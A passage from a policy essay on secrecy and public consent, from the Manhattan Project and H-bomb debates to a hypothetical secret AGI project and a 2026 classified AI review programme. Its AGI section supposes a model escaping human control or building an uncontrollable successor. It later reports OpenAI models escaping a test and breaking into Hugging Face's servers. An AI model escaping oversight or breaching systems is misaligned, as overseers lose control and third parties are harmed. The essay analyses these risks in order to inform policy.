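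Leo Szilard's petition to Truman also failed. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, counts more than 150 signatures, apparently including those on earlier or related versions, and says that Groves delayed the petition's delivery. Groves also commissioned a poll of project scientists. Mitchell reports that over 80 percent favoured a demonstration, but that figure combines different answers. Of the 150 Chicago scientists who replied, 46 percent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, which might still have meant bombing a town. Another 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 11 percent wanted a public demonstration and no military use. Only 15 percent would have left the choice to the armed forces.

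These people understood the bomb, and they raised most of the objections that critics have raised since. Even Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, a member of the Interim Committee, dissented and asked for a warning to Japan. But Stimson and Truman did not have to answer the dissenters publicly, and the dissenters could not take their case to Congress or the newspapers. When Americans judged the bombing, most did not know that anyone inside the project had opposed it.

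### What the public approved

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to exercise that responsibility. He admitted that secrecy had prevented Congress and the public from debating the bomb. He said the scientists had debated it vigorously, but he did not give their arguments. His account was mostly physics and engineering, and according to Pry it helped the Soviet Union separate uranium isotopes. It was therefore more useful to a foreign weapons designer than to a voter who wanted to know whether the bombing had been necessary.

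The government also gave out false information. *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (Kaplan, 2023) reports on declassified documents showing that Groves misled Congress and the public about radiation, at first out of ignorance and eventually on purpose. In November 1945 he told senators that, as he understood it from doctors, radiation was "a very pleasant way to die".

Americans approved overwhelmingly at the time, but their support has since fallen.

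| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945, in person | Approve or disapprove of using the new bomb on Japanese cities | 85% approved, 10% disapproved |
| Fortune, December 1945 | Which of four courses the country should have taken | 54% chose the two bombs as used, 23% many more bombs before Japan could surrender, 14% a demonstration first, under 5% no bombs |
| Gallup, 1990, by phone | Approve or disapprove of using the bomb on the two cities | 53% approved |
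| Gallup, four polls from 1991 to 2005, by phone | The same | 53% to 59% approved |
| Pew, 2015, by phone | Justified or not, with no "not sure" option | 56% justified, 34% not |
| Pew, 2025, online or by phone | Justified, not justified or not sure | 35% justified, 31% not, a third not sure |

The latest figures come from Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025). Part of the recent fall in support for the bombings is due to the new "not sure" option. Among people who took a side, support fell from about 62 percent in 2015 to 53 percent in 2025, a much smaller drop than among all respondents. In 2025, 48 percent of people over 64 called the bombings justified, compared with 27 percent of those under 30.

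It is hard to say which generation's approval should count. People in August 1945 had lived through the war, and many had relatives who expected to invade Japan, but they knew little about the alternatives. People today can read the Franck Report but have nothing at stake in the invasion. Neither group could undo the bombing. None of these polls included a question about whether the government should have built the bomb without telling the public. Pew asked about nuclear weapons in general, and 69 percent said that developing them had made the world less safe.

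By 1946 criticism of the bombing was growing, especially after John Hersey's account of six Hiroshima survivors filled an issue of the New Yorker. Conant urged Stimson to reply. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, which Harper's published in February 1947, Stimson argued that an invasion might have caused over a million American casualties, and that the Interim Committee had considered and rejected both a warning and a demonstration. He told the public a good deal it had not known. But he hardly mentioned the bomb's likely effect on the Soviet Union, which he had often written about in his diary, and most of the wartime casualty estimates that historians have found were lower than his.

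Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombing of Japan was necessary. Bernstein's *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* replies to a 2023 article claiming that it was not. If the important facts are still in dispute after almost 80 years, a government can hardly expect the public to have enough of them to judge its decision within a few weeks.

### The fight over civilian control

Congress came closer to real ratification, because it was debating something it could still change. In October 1945 the War Department's allies introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy and imposed strict secrecy. The House committee heard witnesses for one day and tried to end the hearings there. Scientists came to Washington to object, and Time described a "parade" of them before congressional committees. Sally Cartwright also opposed the bill,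 and a U.S. Capitol Visitor Center exhibit about the secret facility at Oak Ridge records her objection to military control.

Scientists could now criticise the project's management in public too. Szilard told a congressional committee that keeping departments from sharing information had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because people who each knew half of an important idea could not talk to each other. Senator Brien McMahon held long hearings and wrote a rival bill, and the House passed a version of it by 265 to 79. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave the programme to five civilian commissioners, overseen by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but kept tight secrecy rules. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2024), in *Restricted Data*, argues that nuclear secrecy was potentially incompatible with American democracy and that people contested it from the start. In 1946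 its opponents won civilian control of the programme from the army but lost much of the argument over secrecy.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was a real choice about the future. Congress rejected the arrangement the army wanted, and it could have ended American production of atomic bombs. But it could not undo other countries' knowledge that a bomb was possible, and it did not vote on whether Roosevelt had been right to start the project or Truman to use the weapon. The Act is therefore good evidence of consent to civilian control but only weak evidence of consent to those earlier decisions.

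The historian Garry Wills thought the bomb had already changed the people who were approving it. A review of his book *Bomb Power* on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2010) quotes his claim that the bomb "redefined Congress, as an executor of the executive". In *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills' 'Bomb Power'*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein lists errors in the book's first 26 pages. The 1946 Act is also hard to reconcile with Wills's claim, because Congress overruled the army.

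His claim fits later decades better. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026), the Democratic congressman John Garamendi describes a "ratcheting" effect in which Congress only ever adds nuclear weapons. He blames the way Congress is organised and its deference to the military. He notes that Congress regularly requires the president to keep at least 400 land-based missiles, yet has held no hearings on the late and over-budget programme to replace them. Every year Congress can legally refuse to fund nuclear weapons, but it has built its committees, laboratories and defence plans around having them.

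### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials argued in secret about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it, and so did three of the five commissioners, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* recounts. The advisers did not know whether the bomb would work, and feared that a crash programme would take resources away from producing ordinary atomic bombs. They also thought that the United States, with its large coastal cities, had more to lose than the Soviet Union in a world with such weapons.

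The debate over the H-bomb was secret until 1 November, when Senator Edwin Johnson revealed it on a television programme about atomic secrecy (Wellerstein 2021, *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*). Johnson was arguing that the secrecy rules were not too strict. He said the scientists were longing to tell the world their big secret, which was that they wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hardly anyone noticed until the Washington Post reported his remarks on 18 November.

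Truman was furious, and at the end of January he told David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that they could have re-examined the question quietly if Johnson had kept silent. After so much excited talk, Truman said, he had no alternative but to go ahead. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act. Public opinion therefore influenced the decision, but the public had heard about the weapon and not the advisers' case against it. Even most of the people Truman's officials consulted were "flying blind", according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, because they did not know how powerful existing American bombs were.

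Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and secretly ordered officials to release nothing more without his approval. A few weeks later, four physicists discussed the bomb on national radio. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed their broadcast as *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), along with an attack on it by Lilienthal, although he had opposed a crash programme. That spring, the Atomic Energy Commission made Scientific American destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article by Hans Bethe, one of the four physicists.

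Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, this decision could have been reversed. The United States did not test a full-scale hydrogen device until November 1952, 33 months after the announcement, and Congress could have cut off the money before then. But the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American in 1975, Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged that their opposition had been basically correct. Voters who might have agreed with the advisers in 1950 could not read their reasons while there was still time to stop the bomb.

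### When an AGI project could no longer take no for an answer

A government that trained AGI in secret and told the public six months later could publish the budget, the safety tests and the dissenting memos, and so could meet the first condition better than Truman's government did. But the officials might not know the most important facts themselves. In August 1945 anyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas the builders of an AGI might still be unsure, six months after training it, what goals it had or what it would do with more power.

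Whether the public could still refuse would depend on what the project had done in those six months. If every copy of the model were in government data centres, the government could delete them all in a day. But the engineers would still remember how to build another, and rivals would have learned that it was possible. Congress was in roughly this position after Hiroshima, when it could decide how the country would live with atomic technology but could not undo the knowledge that it existed.

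Deleting the model would do more damage as people came to depend on it. By the sixth month it might be defending the power grid, planning the army's supplies and designing the chips for its successor. Voters could still legally switch it off, but they would have to accept blackouts to do so. This could happen without the project intending it. Garamendi's ratchet shows how a choice can remain legally open for decades while the institutions around it make one answer almost unthinkable.

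AGI could also let its owners ignore the public's refusal. In November 1946 Truman had the world's only atomic bombs, but they couldn't help him win an American election or govern without Congress, and his party lost both houses. AGI would be much more useful for this because, as Bullock and colleagues warn, a government that had it would depend less on people's cooperation. A president who controlled AGI might lose a vote on the project and continue it anyway. If the model had escaped human control, even a president who respected the vote could not carry it out.

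The public might have little time to debate. The United States took almost a year after Hiroshima to settle who would control atomic energy. Unlike atomic bombs, AGI could improve itself during a debate that long, and on Aschenbrenner's timetable the debate could end too late for its result to matter.

Supporters of a secret project can argue that delay may also do irreversible harm. If China reached superintelligence while Americans were still debating, their vote might have no effect. This is a serious argument for continuing to train the model, but it does not show that the project must also connect the model to weapons or let it design its successor before anyone outside the project has approved. The argument also depends on the rival being close. In 1944, the people who knew that Germany had no bomb were running the Manhattan Project, and they continued it anyway.

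To keep the power to refuse, Congress could let the project take an urgent step in secret but require it to reverse the step after 60 days unless Congress had voted publicly to allow it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a similar limit on unauthorised military action. Presidents have got round it by denying that their operations counted as hostilities, so the AGI rule would have to name the specific acts it covers. It would also have to cover only steps that the project could reverse. The project would therefore need to keep the old systems running, retain staff who could work without the model, and store the model's weights where a court or committee could confirm their deletion.

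The remaining condition is that the project must not have produced the approval it relies on. Approval based on good results can meet this condition. If AGI cured a common cancer, people would have an excellent reason to be glad someone had built it, just as soldiers in 1945 had reason to be glad they did not have to invade Japan. Approval would be worth much less if the project's models chose which news people saw, answered their questions about the project, or drafted the arguments on both sides. Voters in 1945 could at least hear from scientists who had left the laboratories. An AGI project would need to let its own dissenters speak and keep its models out of the public debate about the project.

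Some steps cannot be reversed if the public later rejects them. Releasing the model's weights is one, because nobody can recall every copy. Giving one person sole command of the model may be another, and so may letting the model build a successor that its engineers cannot control. These possibilities are already known, so a government could ask the public about them before the project began.

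## Does secrecy stay within the reasons given for it?

Suppose the public agreed in advance that an AGI project could hide its model weights and training methods. Officials would still have to decide every day whether a particular email, test result or accident report came under that permission. American experience suggests they would hide much more than the public had agreed to. Overclassification means classifying information unnecessarily, at too high a level or for too long. Even the people who supervise the classification system admit that it is common.

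### Why classification tends to grow

An analyst deciding whether to mark a memo Secret risks more by leaving it unmarked. If the unmarked memo helps an enemy, she may lose her clearance and her job, and could even go to prison. If she marks it needlessly, probably nothing will happen to her. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need, and allows penalties for overclassifying. But agencies hardly ever impose those penalties, and outsiders can't complain about a memo they have never seen. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, described the same imbalance in 2004. It wrote that officials risked criminal, civil and internal penalties for sharing information, while nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassifying it.

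Markings also spread through copying. Only certain officials may declare something a new secret, but anyone with a clearance who quotes or paraphrases it must copy its marking. A document takes the level of the most sensitive sentence in it. If an engineer on an AGI project pasted one line from a Top Secret test report into a request for more staff, the whole request would become Top Secret. In 2012 agencies reported about 73,000 decisions to create a secret and 95 million to copy one, or about 1,300 copies for each new secret. Writers are supposed to mark each paragraph so that readers can see which parts are harmless, but someone still has to extract and release those parts.

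The people doing the copying rely on written guides that list what is secret, at what level and until when. Government inspectors check some of these guides, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers nine, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the military research agency DARPA. Eight had faults. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader, and two did not give a level for each item. Nine guides is a small sample, and some of the faults were as minor as a missing signature. But a reader who finds no clear answer in the guide will probably choose the higher marking because it is safer.

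Secrecy also protects people who have made mistakes. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment, but officials with something to hide often make the classification decision themselves. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents that referred to experiments on humans and might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

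A plane crash shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell when secrecy goes beyond the reasons given for it. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, arguing that disclosure would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy. It described an engine fire and heat shields that the Air Force should have fitted but hadn't, and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment. An appeals court later declined to call the Air Force's claim a fraud, because details of how the bomber worked might have been useful to an enemy. That may be right,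 but the same argument would justify withholding the report on nearly any accident in an AGI project.

### Information that is "born secret"

Nuclear information comes under a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 restrict all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government has decided to release it. People call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to judge it dangerous. The government interprets the rule as covering even a private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books. The ordinary system covers only information that the government owns, controls or has paid for, and only after an official classifies it.

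The government relied on this rule in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. No higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows the government to classify a citizen's own ideas.

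If Congress wrote a similar rule for AGI, officials could keep everything hidden by doing nothing. Nuclear secrets are also exempt from the automatic expiry dates that apply to most other secrets. The Energy Department did not reveal 204 of the government's nuclear tests until 1993. Deciding what to keep secret would be harder for AI, too. Few people outside weapons laboratories need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but a better way of training a frontier model might also improve translation software or weather forecasts. Thousands of researchers at private companies and universities are already looking for better training methods.

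### How much is overclassified?

Congress set up a commission on government secrecy in 1994 under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its 1997 report treated secrecy as a form of regulation. The government publishes most of its regulations, but citizens usually can't see those that limit what they may know. The commissioners concluded that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. By definition, disclosing any one Top Secret document could do "exceptionally grave damage", but officials were creating about 400,000 of them a year, and it is hard to believe that so many met that standard.

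The 9/11 Commission was more concerned that agencies had hidden information from one another, but it also found that keeping information from the public could be dangerous. Three weeks before the attacks, the FBI had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who was taking flying lessons, and the commissioners thought that publicity about his arrest might have derailed the plot. Some of the Commission's own records remain classified against its stated wishes. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to presidents before the attacks and 17 interview transcripts.

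Officials have estimated that from about half to about 90 percent of classification is unnecessary. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council, said in 1991 that only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, put overclassification at about half when members pressed her for a number. William Leonard, who then ran the Information Security Oversight Office, thought it was more than half. Thomas Kean, the 9/11 Commission's chairman, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

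These officials knew the system well, but they were giving impressions rather than counts. In 2006, after agencies had quietly removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives, the Oversight Office examined 1,353 of them. It judged that 64 percent met the standard for secrecy, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were doubtful. These were old records that researchers had already been able to read, so they are weak evidence about recent secrets. Still, the audit suggests that the real rate of unjustified secrecy may be well below the officials' guesses but high enough to matter.

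In its latest annual report, dated August 2025, the Oversight Office told the president that overclassification was a longstanding problem that eroded public trust and put national security at risk. It didn't estimate what share of secrets are overclassified, and nobody has a good estimate. To produce one, independent reviewers would have to read a random sample of current secrets and judge what harm releasing each would do, which is partly a guess about how an enemy would use it. They would also have to count the cases where officials fail to protect dangerous information.

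There is good evidence that overclassification is common, but not of how common it is. Even the number of secrets is uncertain. One agency might count a chain of 40 emails as one decision, and another as 40. The Information Security Oversight Office said in its report for 2018 that reforming its data collection would take several years. The data chapter of its 2024 report covers spending, staff and the officials who can create secrets, but not how many secrets they create. The spending figures aren't reliable either. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, describes the reported cost of clearance investigations as volatile. Published totals may also leave out secrets whose existence officials hide.

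### The secret rules for reviewing AI models

The closest AI case began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks. The agencies would also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide which models had crossed it.

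The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it disclaims mandatory licensing.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models inside the government. The public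 had never had a firm right to the results. Earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But CAISI had been publishing useful findings, including security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A letter from five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), describes an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic on 12 June. Using export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, the department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it. Officials later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting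 past a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the government's AI review rules, puts the order's deadline at ninety minutes.

For the next 18 days Anthropic and the department negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without publishing who they were or how it had chosen them, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, after talks with the administration. People relying on these models could not tell what standard Anthropic had failed to meet or what the government would require next time. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with the treasury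 secretary, Scott Bessent. The public does not know how much those concerns influenced the decision.

The agencies finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. When asked why the public could not see it, a White House official said that although "things are unclassified", that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. American allies did not know whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners.

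### The objections, and the refusal

Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage AI technology, but argued that published findings helped American researchers and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The five Democrats sent nine questions about standards, legal authority and appeals, and asked for an unclassified answer with a secret annex if necessary. They also warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice might switch to a Chinese one.

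In September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump calling for the government to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. The signatories accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts, but worried that rules known only to the largest AI companies would favour those companies. In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported in October that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework.

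On 30 October the government answered Protect Democracy's suit by refusing to release the records, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records officials found, which total 60 pages. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The last is a draft of the executive order from May, which the government offered as the only record covering its legal authority. The government withheld all 60 pages in full, saying it could not separate out any part that was safe to release.

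It cited the national security exemption, among other grounds, for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps he was wrong, or perhaps officials classified some of it later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision. Classifying it then would be lawful, but the document would have become a national security secret only after people asked to read it.

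### The case for withholding

The administration has said little in public to defend its secrecy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework is being kept private for national security and because the document is still changing. In October the government added that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which companies had supplied for national security. It also claimed protection for internal deliberations and for information shared under a 2015 cybersecurity law.

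There is a stronger case for secrecy. If the NSA published its tests, a company could train a model to score just under the threshold, and hackers could read the questions as a list of attacks the NSA thinks are possible. Publishing a test based on a newly found weakness in cryptography would reveal the weakness. A list of trusted partners would tell foreign spies which organisations have powerful unreleased models, and they would start with the least secure one. The order also calls for rules on cybersecurity and insider risk when the government has access to a model. If the framework sets these out, an attacker could study them for gaps. The Congressional Research Service, though not arguing for secrecy, warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Companies might also refuse to join a voluntary scheme if it exposed their customers.

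This is a good reason to hide the tests, the list of partners and some passages of the framework, but not to hide who makes a decision, what kinds of ability count against a model or how a company can appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction, telling Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The claim that all seven pages are too dangerous to release is particularly hard to accept, since the published order already gives the framework's purpose and its 30-day limit. Agencies revise published rules all the time, so the possibility that the framework will change is no reason to hide it.

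The secrecy may also work better against Americans than against China. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those who attended the August meeting. A foreign intelligence service could try to get the framework from any of them, which voters and most members of Congress can't do. Security reviewers have described OpenAI and Anthropic as highly vulnerable to state hackers.

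### What officials hid, layer by layer

The table sorts the case by the four layers of secrecy.

| Layer | What the public knows | What officials have withheld or left unclear | How good is the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secrets | The NSA has a secret test of models' cyber abilities | The test's contents and methods | Strong, because publication would spoil the test and might help attackers |
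| Capabilities and accidents | What companies choose to report, and CAISI's older findings | Benchmark results, and reportedly CAISI's new findings | Strong for a flaw nobody has fixed, weak for general results |
| Existence and budget | The review exists, and which agencies run it | What it costs | None given; the order relies on existing funds |
| Aims, rules and decisions | The broad aim, the 30-day limit and the disclaimer of licensing | The framework, the threshold, the partners and how officials choose them, and the legal authority | Good for some names and exact thresholds, weak for the rest |

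The companies have sometimes been more open about the second layer than the government has. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Protect Democracy, within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the break-in, and independent evaluators had published their own analysis. But people trying to prevent another escape can't find out whether the government's review tests for that risk.

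By Pozen's measures, the framework is a fairly shallow secret. Dozens of people in competing companies and several agencies have read it, and outsiders know its title, date and length and roughly what it covers. That knowledge allowed senators, campaigners and a nonprofit to challenge the government over it. Some decisions made under the framework could be much deeper secrets. If officials privately asked a company to weaken a model or delay it by a month, and the company agreed, the public might never learn of the request. The five senators evidently had this in mind, because they asked how the administration records changes to a model that it requests informally.

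Second-order publicity is the principle that decisions about what to keep secret should be made in public. The decision to classify the benchmark partly met this standard. The president announced it in a published order, so anyone could dispute it, though Congress had not debated it. The framework fares worse because no published decision made it secret, and the public learned of its secrecy from an unnamed official and from reporters' sources. The framework also contains the rules of the review, which should be public under this principle.

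This programme is only a few months old and reflects the habits of one administration, so it can't prove that every AI programme would go the same way. But conditions were fairly favourable to openness, because private companies owned the models, participation was officially voluntary, and the order did not make the framework secret. Officials still went from hiding a test to hiding the rules around it in about two months. They would find that step easier in a national AGI project, because they would own the model and could classify nearly every document about it.

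### Expiry, outside review and published thresholds

The simplest limit on secrecy is an end date. Officials who classify something now usually set it to expire within ten years, and records that historians might want are generally declassified after 25 years. But agencies can obtain exemptions, and in August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office issued a new list of exemptions that apply at 25, 50 and 75 years. In 1997 Moynihan's commission proposed stricter terms, under which most secrets would have expired after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them, and nearly all the rest after 30. Congress did not pass the proposal.

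Even ten years would be far too long to keep most of an AGI project's secrets. Congress could set a separate term for each kind of secret. The weights might stay secret for as long as anyone could misuse them. Test results might stay secret for 90 days, and the details of an accident until engineers had fixed the cause, but for no more than six months. An official who wanted more time would have to give a signed, written reason, and the project would publish the number of extensions. Extensions could still become routine, as the 9/11 records suggest, but the published number would show it.

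The review of a model can have a deadline as well. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, proposes that a company should be free to release its model when the deadline passes, unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. That would be risky if the testers had run out of time on a dangerous model, so the government would have to be able to use the power quickly. A government project might never release its model, so its deadline could instead apply to telling the public what the reviewers had decided.

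Reviewers outside the agency that classified the information can also correct its mistakes. An interagency panel already hears appeals from people who want a document declassified, and it has overruled agencies at least in part in most of the cases it has decided. This is further evidence of overclassification, though people tend to appeal when they have reason to think a document is harmless. Thomas, the Oversight Office's director, has issued new guidance to make the panel more open and efficient (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*). But the panel's members are executive branch officials, and appeals can take years. The Public Interest Declassification Board has a wider membership, with four of its nine members appointed by congressional leaders, but it can only advise.

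An AGI project would need a faster and more independent way to settle disputes over secrecy. A small panel of engineers, lawyers and historians from outside the project, all with security clearances, could rule on each dispute within 30 days. If the panel decided to release something, its decision would take effect unless the president overruled it in writing, and the panel would publicly announce any such override.

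De Mooy would also have the government publish the threshold for review while keeping the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules stated the encryption key length or computer speed at which a company needed permission to export a product, while the government kept its methods of assessing the danger classified. The obvious equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, and earlier American rules and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A company can measure this before training begins. But De Mooy warns that it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms need less computing and a little extra training can give an existing model new abilities.

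A threshold based on abilities would work better. The government could say, for example, that it will review any model able to break into well-defended networks without human help. It would keep the tests and exact passing scores secret, and could change them without showing companies how to cheat. Companies would know roughly what to expect, and the public could debate whether the list of abilities was too long or too short. De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and give prompt notice of any restriction. The Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates federal AI policy, could recommend publishing these figures without waiting for Congress.

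Nobody has managed to measure overclassification across the whole government, but a new project could measure its own from the start. Every three months, cleared reviewers could draw a few hundred of its secrets at random, check them against the public rules and publish the share that broke them. Managers could then try to reduce that share, and officials who marked everything Top Secret would run some risk of being caught. AI might make the work cheaper. The Declassification Board reports that the CIA showed it tools for speeding up declassification, and that a research laboratory is testing AI for the same purpose. People should still make the final judgement, and the project should not use its own model to decide which of its secrets the public may see.

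## Are leaks an acceptable check on a secret project?

Reviewers with security clearances could catch some needless secrecy in an AGI project, but only if the government gave them access. Otherwise the public might have to rely on leaks, in which someone with access to classified information releases it without permission. Leaks have exposed secret programmes that judges and legislators had allowed to continue. But leakers are unelected and break the law.

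### Sagar's case for tolerating leaks

Sagar argues for leaks because he doubts that legislators and judges can check a secret project for the public when they depend on the executive for information. Members of Congress who hear something troubling in a briefing can't lawfully reveal it or hold a public inquiry. They investigate well once a secret is public, but someone else usually has to reveal it first.

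Sagar is uneasy about depending on a leaker, a single unelected official who overrules elected ones and may know only some of the facts. Most leakers also stay anonymous because they fear retaliation, and Sagar points out that this makes it hard for the public to tell when a leak serves partisan interests. If an unnamed engineer told a newspaper that an AGI project had skipped a safety test, readers could not know whether she was worried about safety or wanted a rival team's budget for her own.

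Sagar would therefore keep leaking illegal. His reason, according to Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, is that no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. But he thinks an official can be morally justified in breaking the law under five conditions, which a review on Lawfare sets out:

1. The disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
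3. It does not threaten public safety out of proportion to the abuse.
4. It is as limited in scope and scale as possible.
5. The official makes it openly, so that others can judge her motives.

The third condition requires a leaker to estimate the harm from disclosure, which Sagar thinks even judges can't do well. The fifth requires her to risk prison, so few leakers meet it. Sagar concludes that the public must tolerate anonymous leaks too, while treating them sceptically, because it has no other credible check. Shafer finds the conditions too restrictive and thinks Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do.

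Sagar's first condition fits AGI badly. Officials who accepted a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to stay ahead of China might not be breaking any law or exceeding their authority. An engineer who followed Sagar's conditions might have to keep quiet about the decision voters most needed to hear about.

### Why governments let many leaks pass

Presidents denounce leaks, but until 2013 the government had brought fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in its history, according to beSpacific's summary of the law review article *The Leaky Leviathan*. In the article, Pozen (2013) argued that the government tolerates many leaks because they are useful to it. Senior officials leak to win arguments with one another or to test an idea on the public. The White House also "plants" secrets, giving them to reporters without attaching anyone's name. A plant works only if readers think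 it might be a real leak. If the government punished every real leaker, readers would conclude that any unpunished story was official propaganda.

In a reply, Sagar (2013) put more weight on legal, technical and political obstacles to stopping leaks. Later cases give some support to each. The Obama administration prosecuted more leakers than all earlier administrations combined, according to ACS (2017), a lawyers' organisation, and email and phone records had made leakers easier to trace, which suggests that technical obstacles had held back earlier prosecutions. Senior officials still fared better. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who had given his biographer notebooks containing secrets, got probation and a fine in 2015, while Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, got more than five years in prison in 2018 for sending a news site one report.

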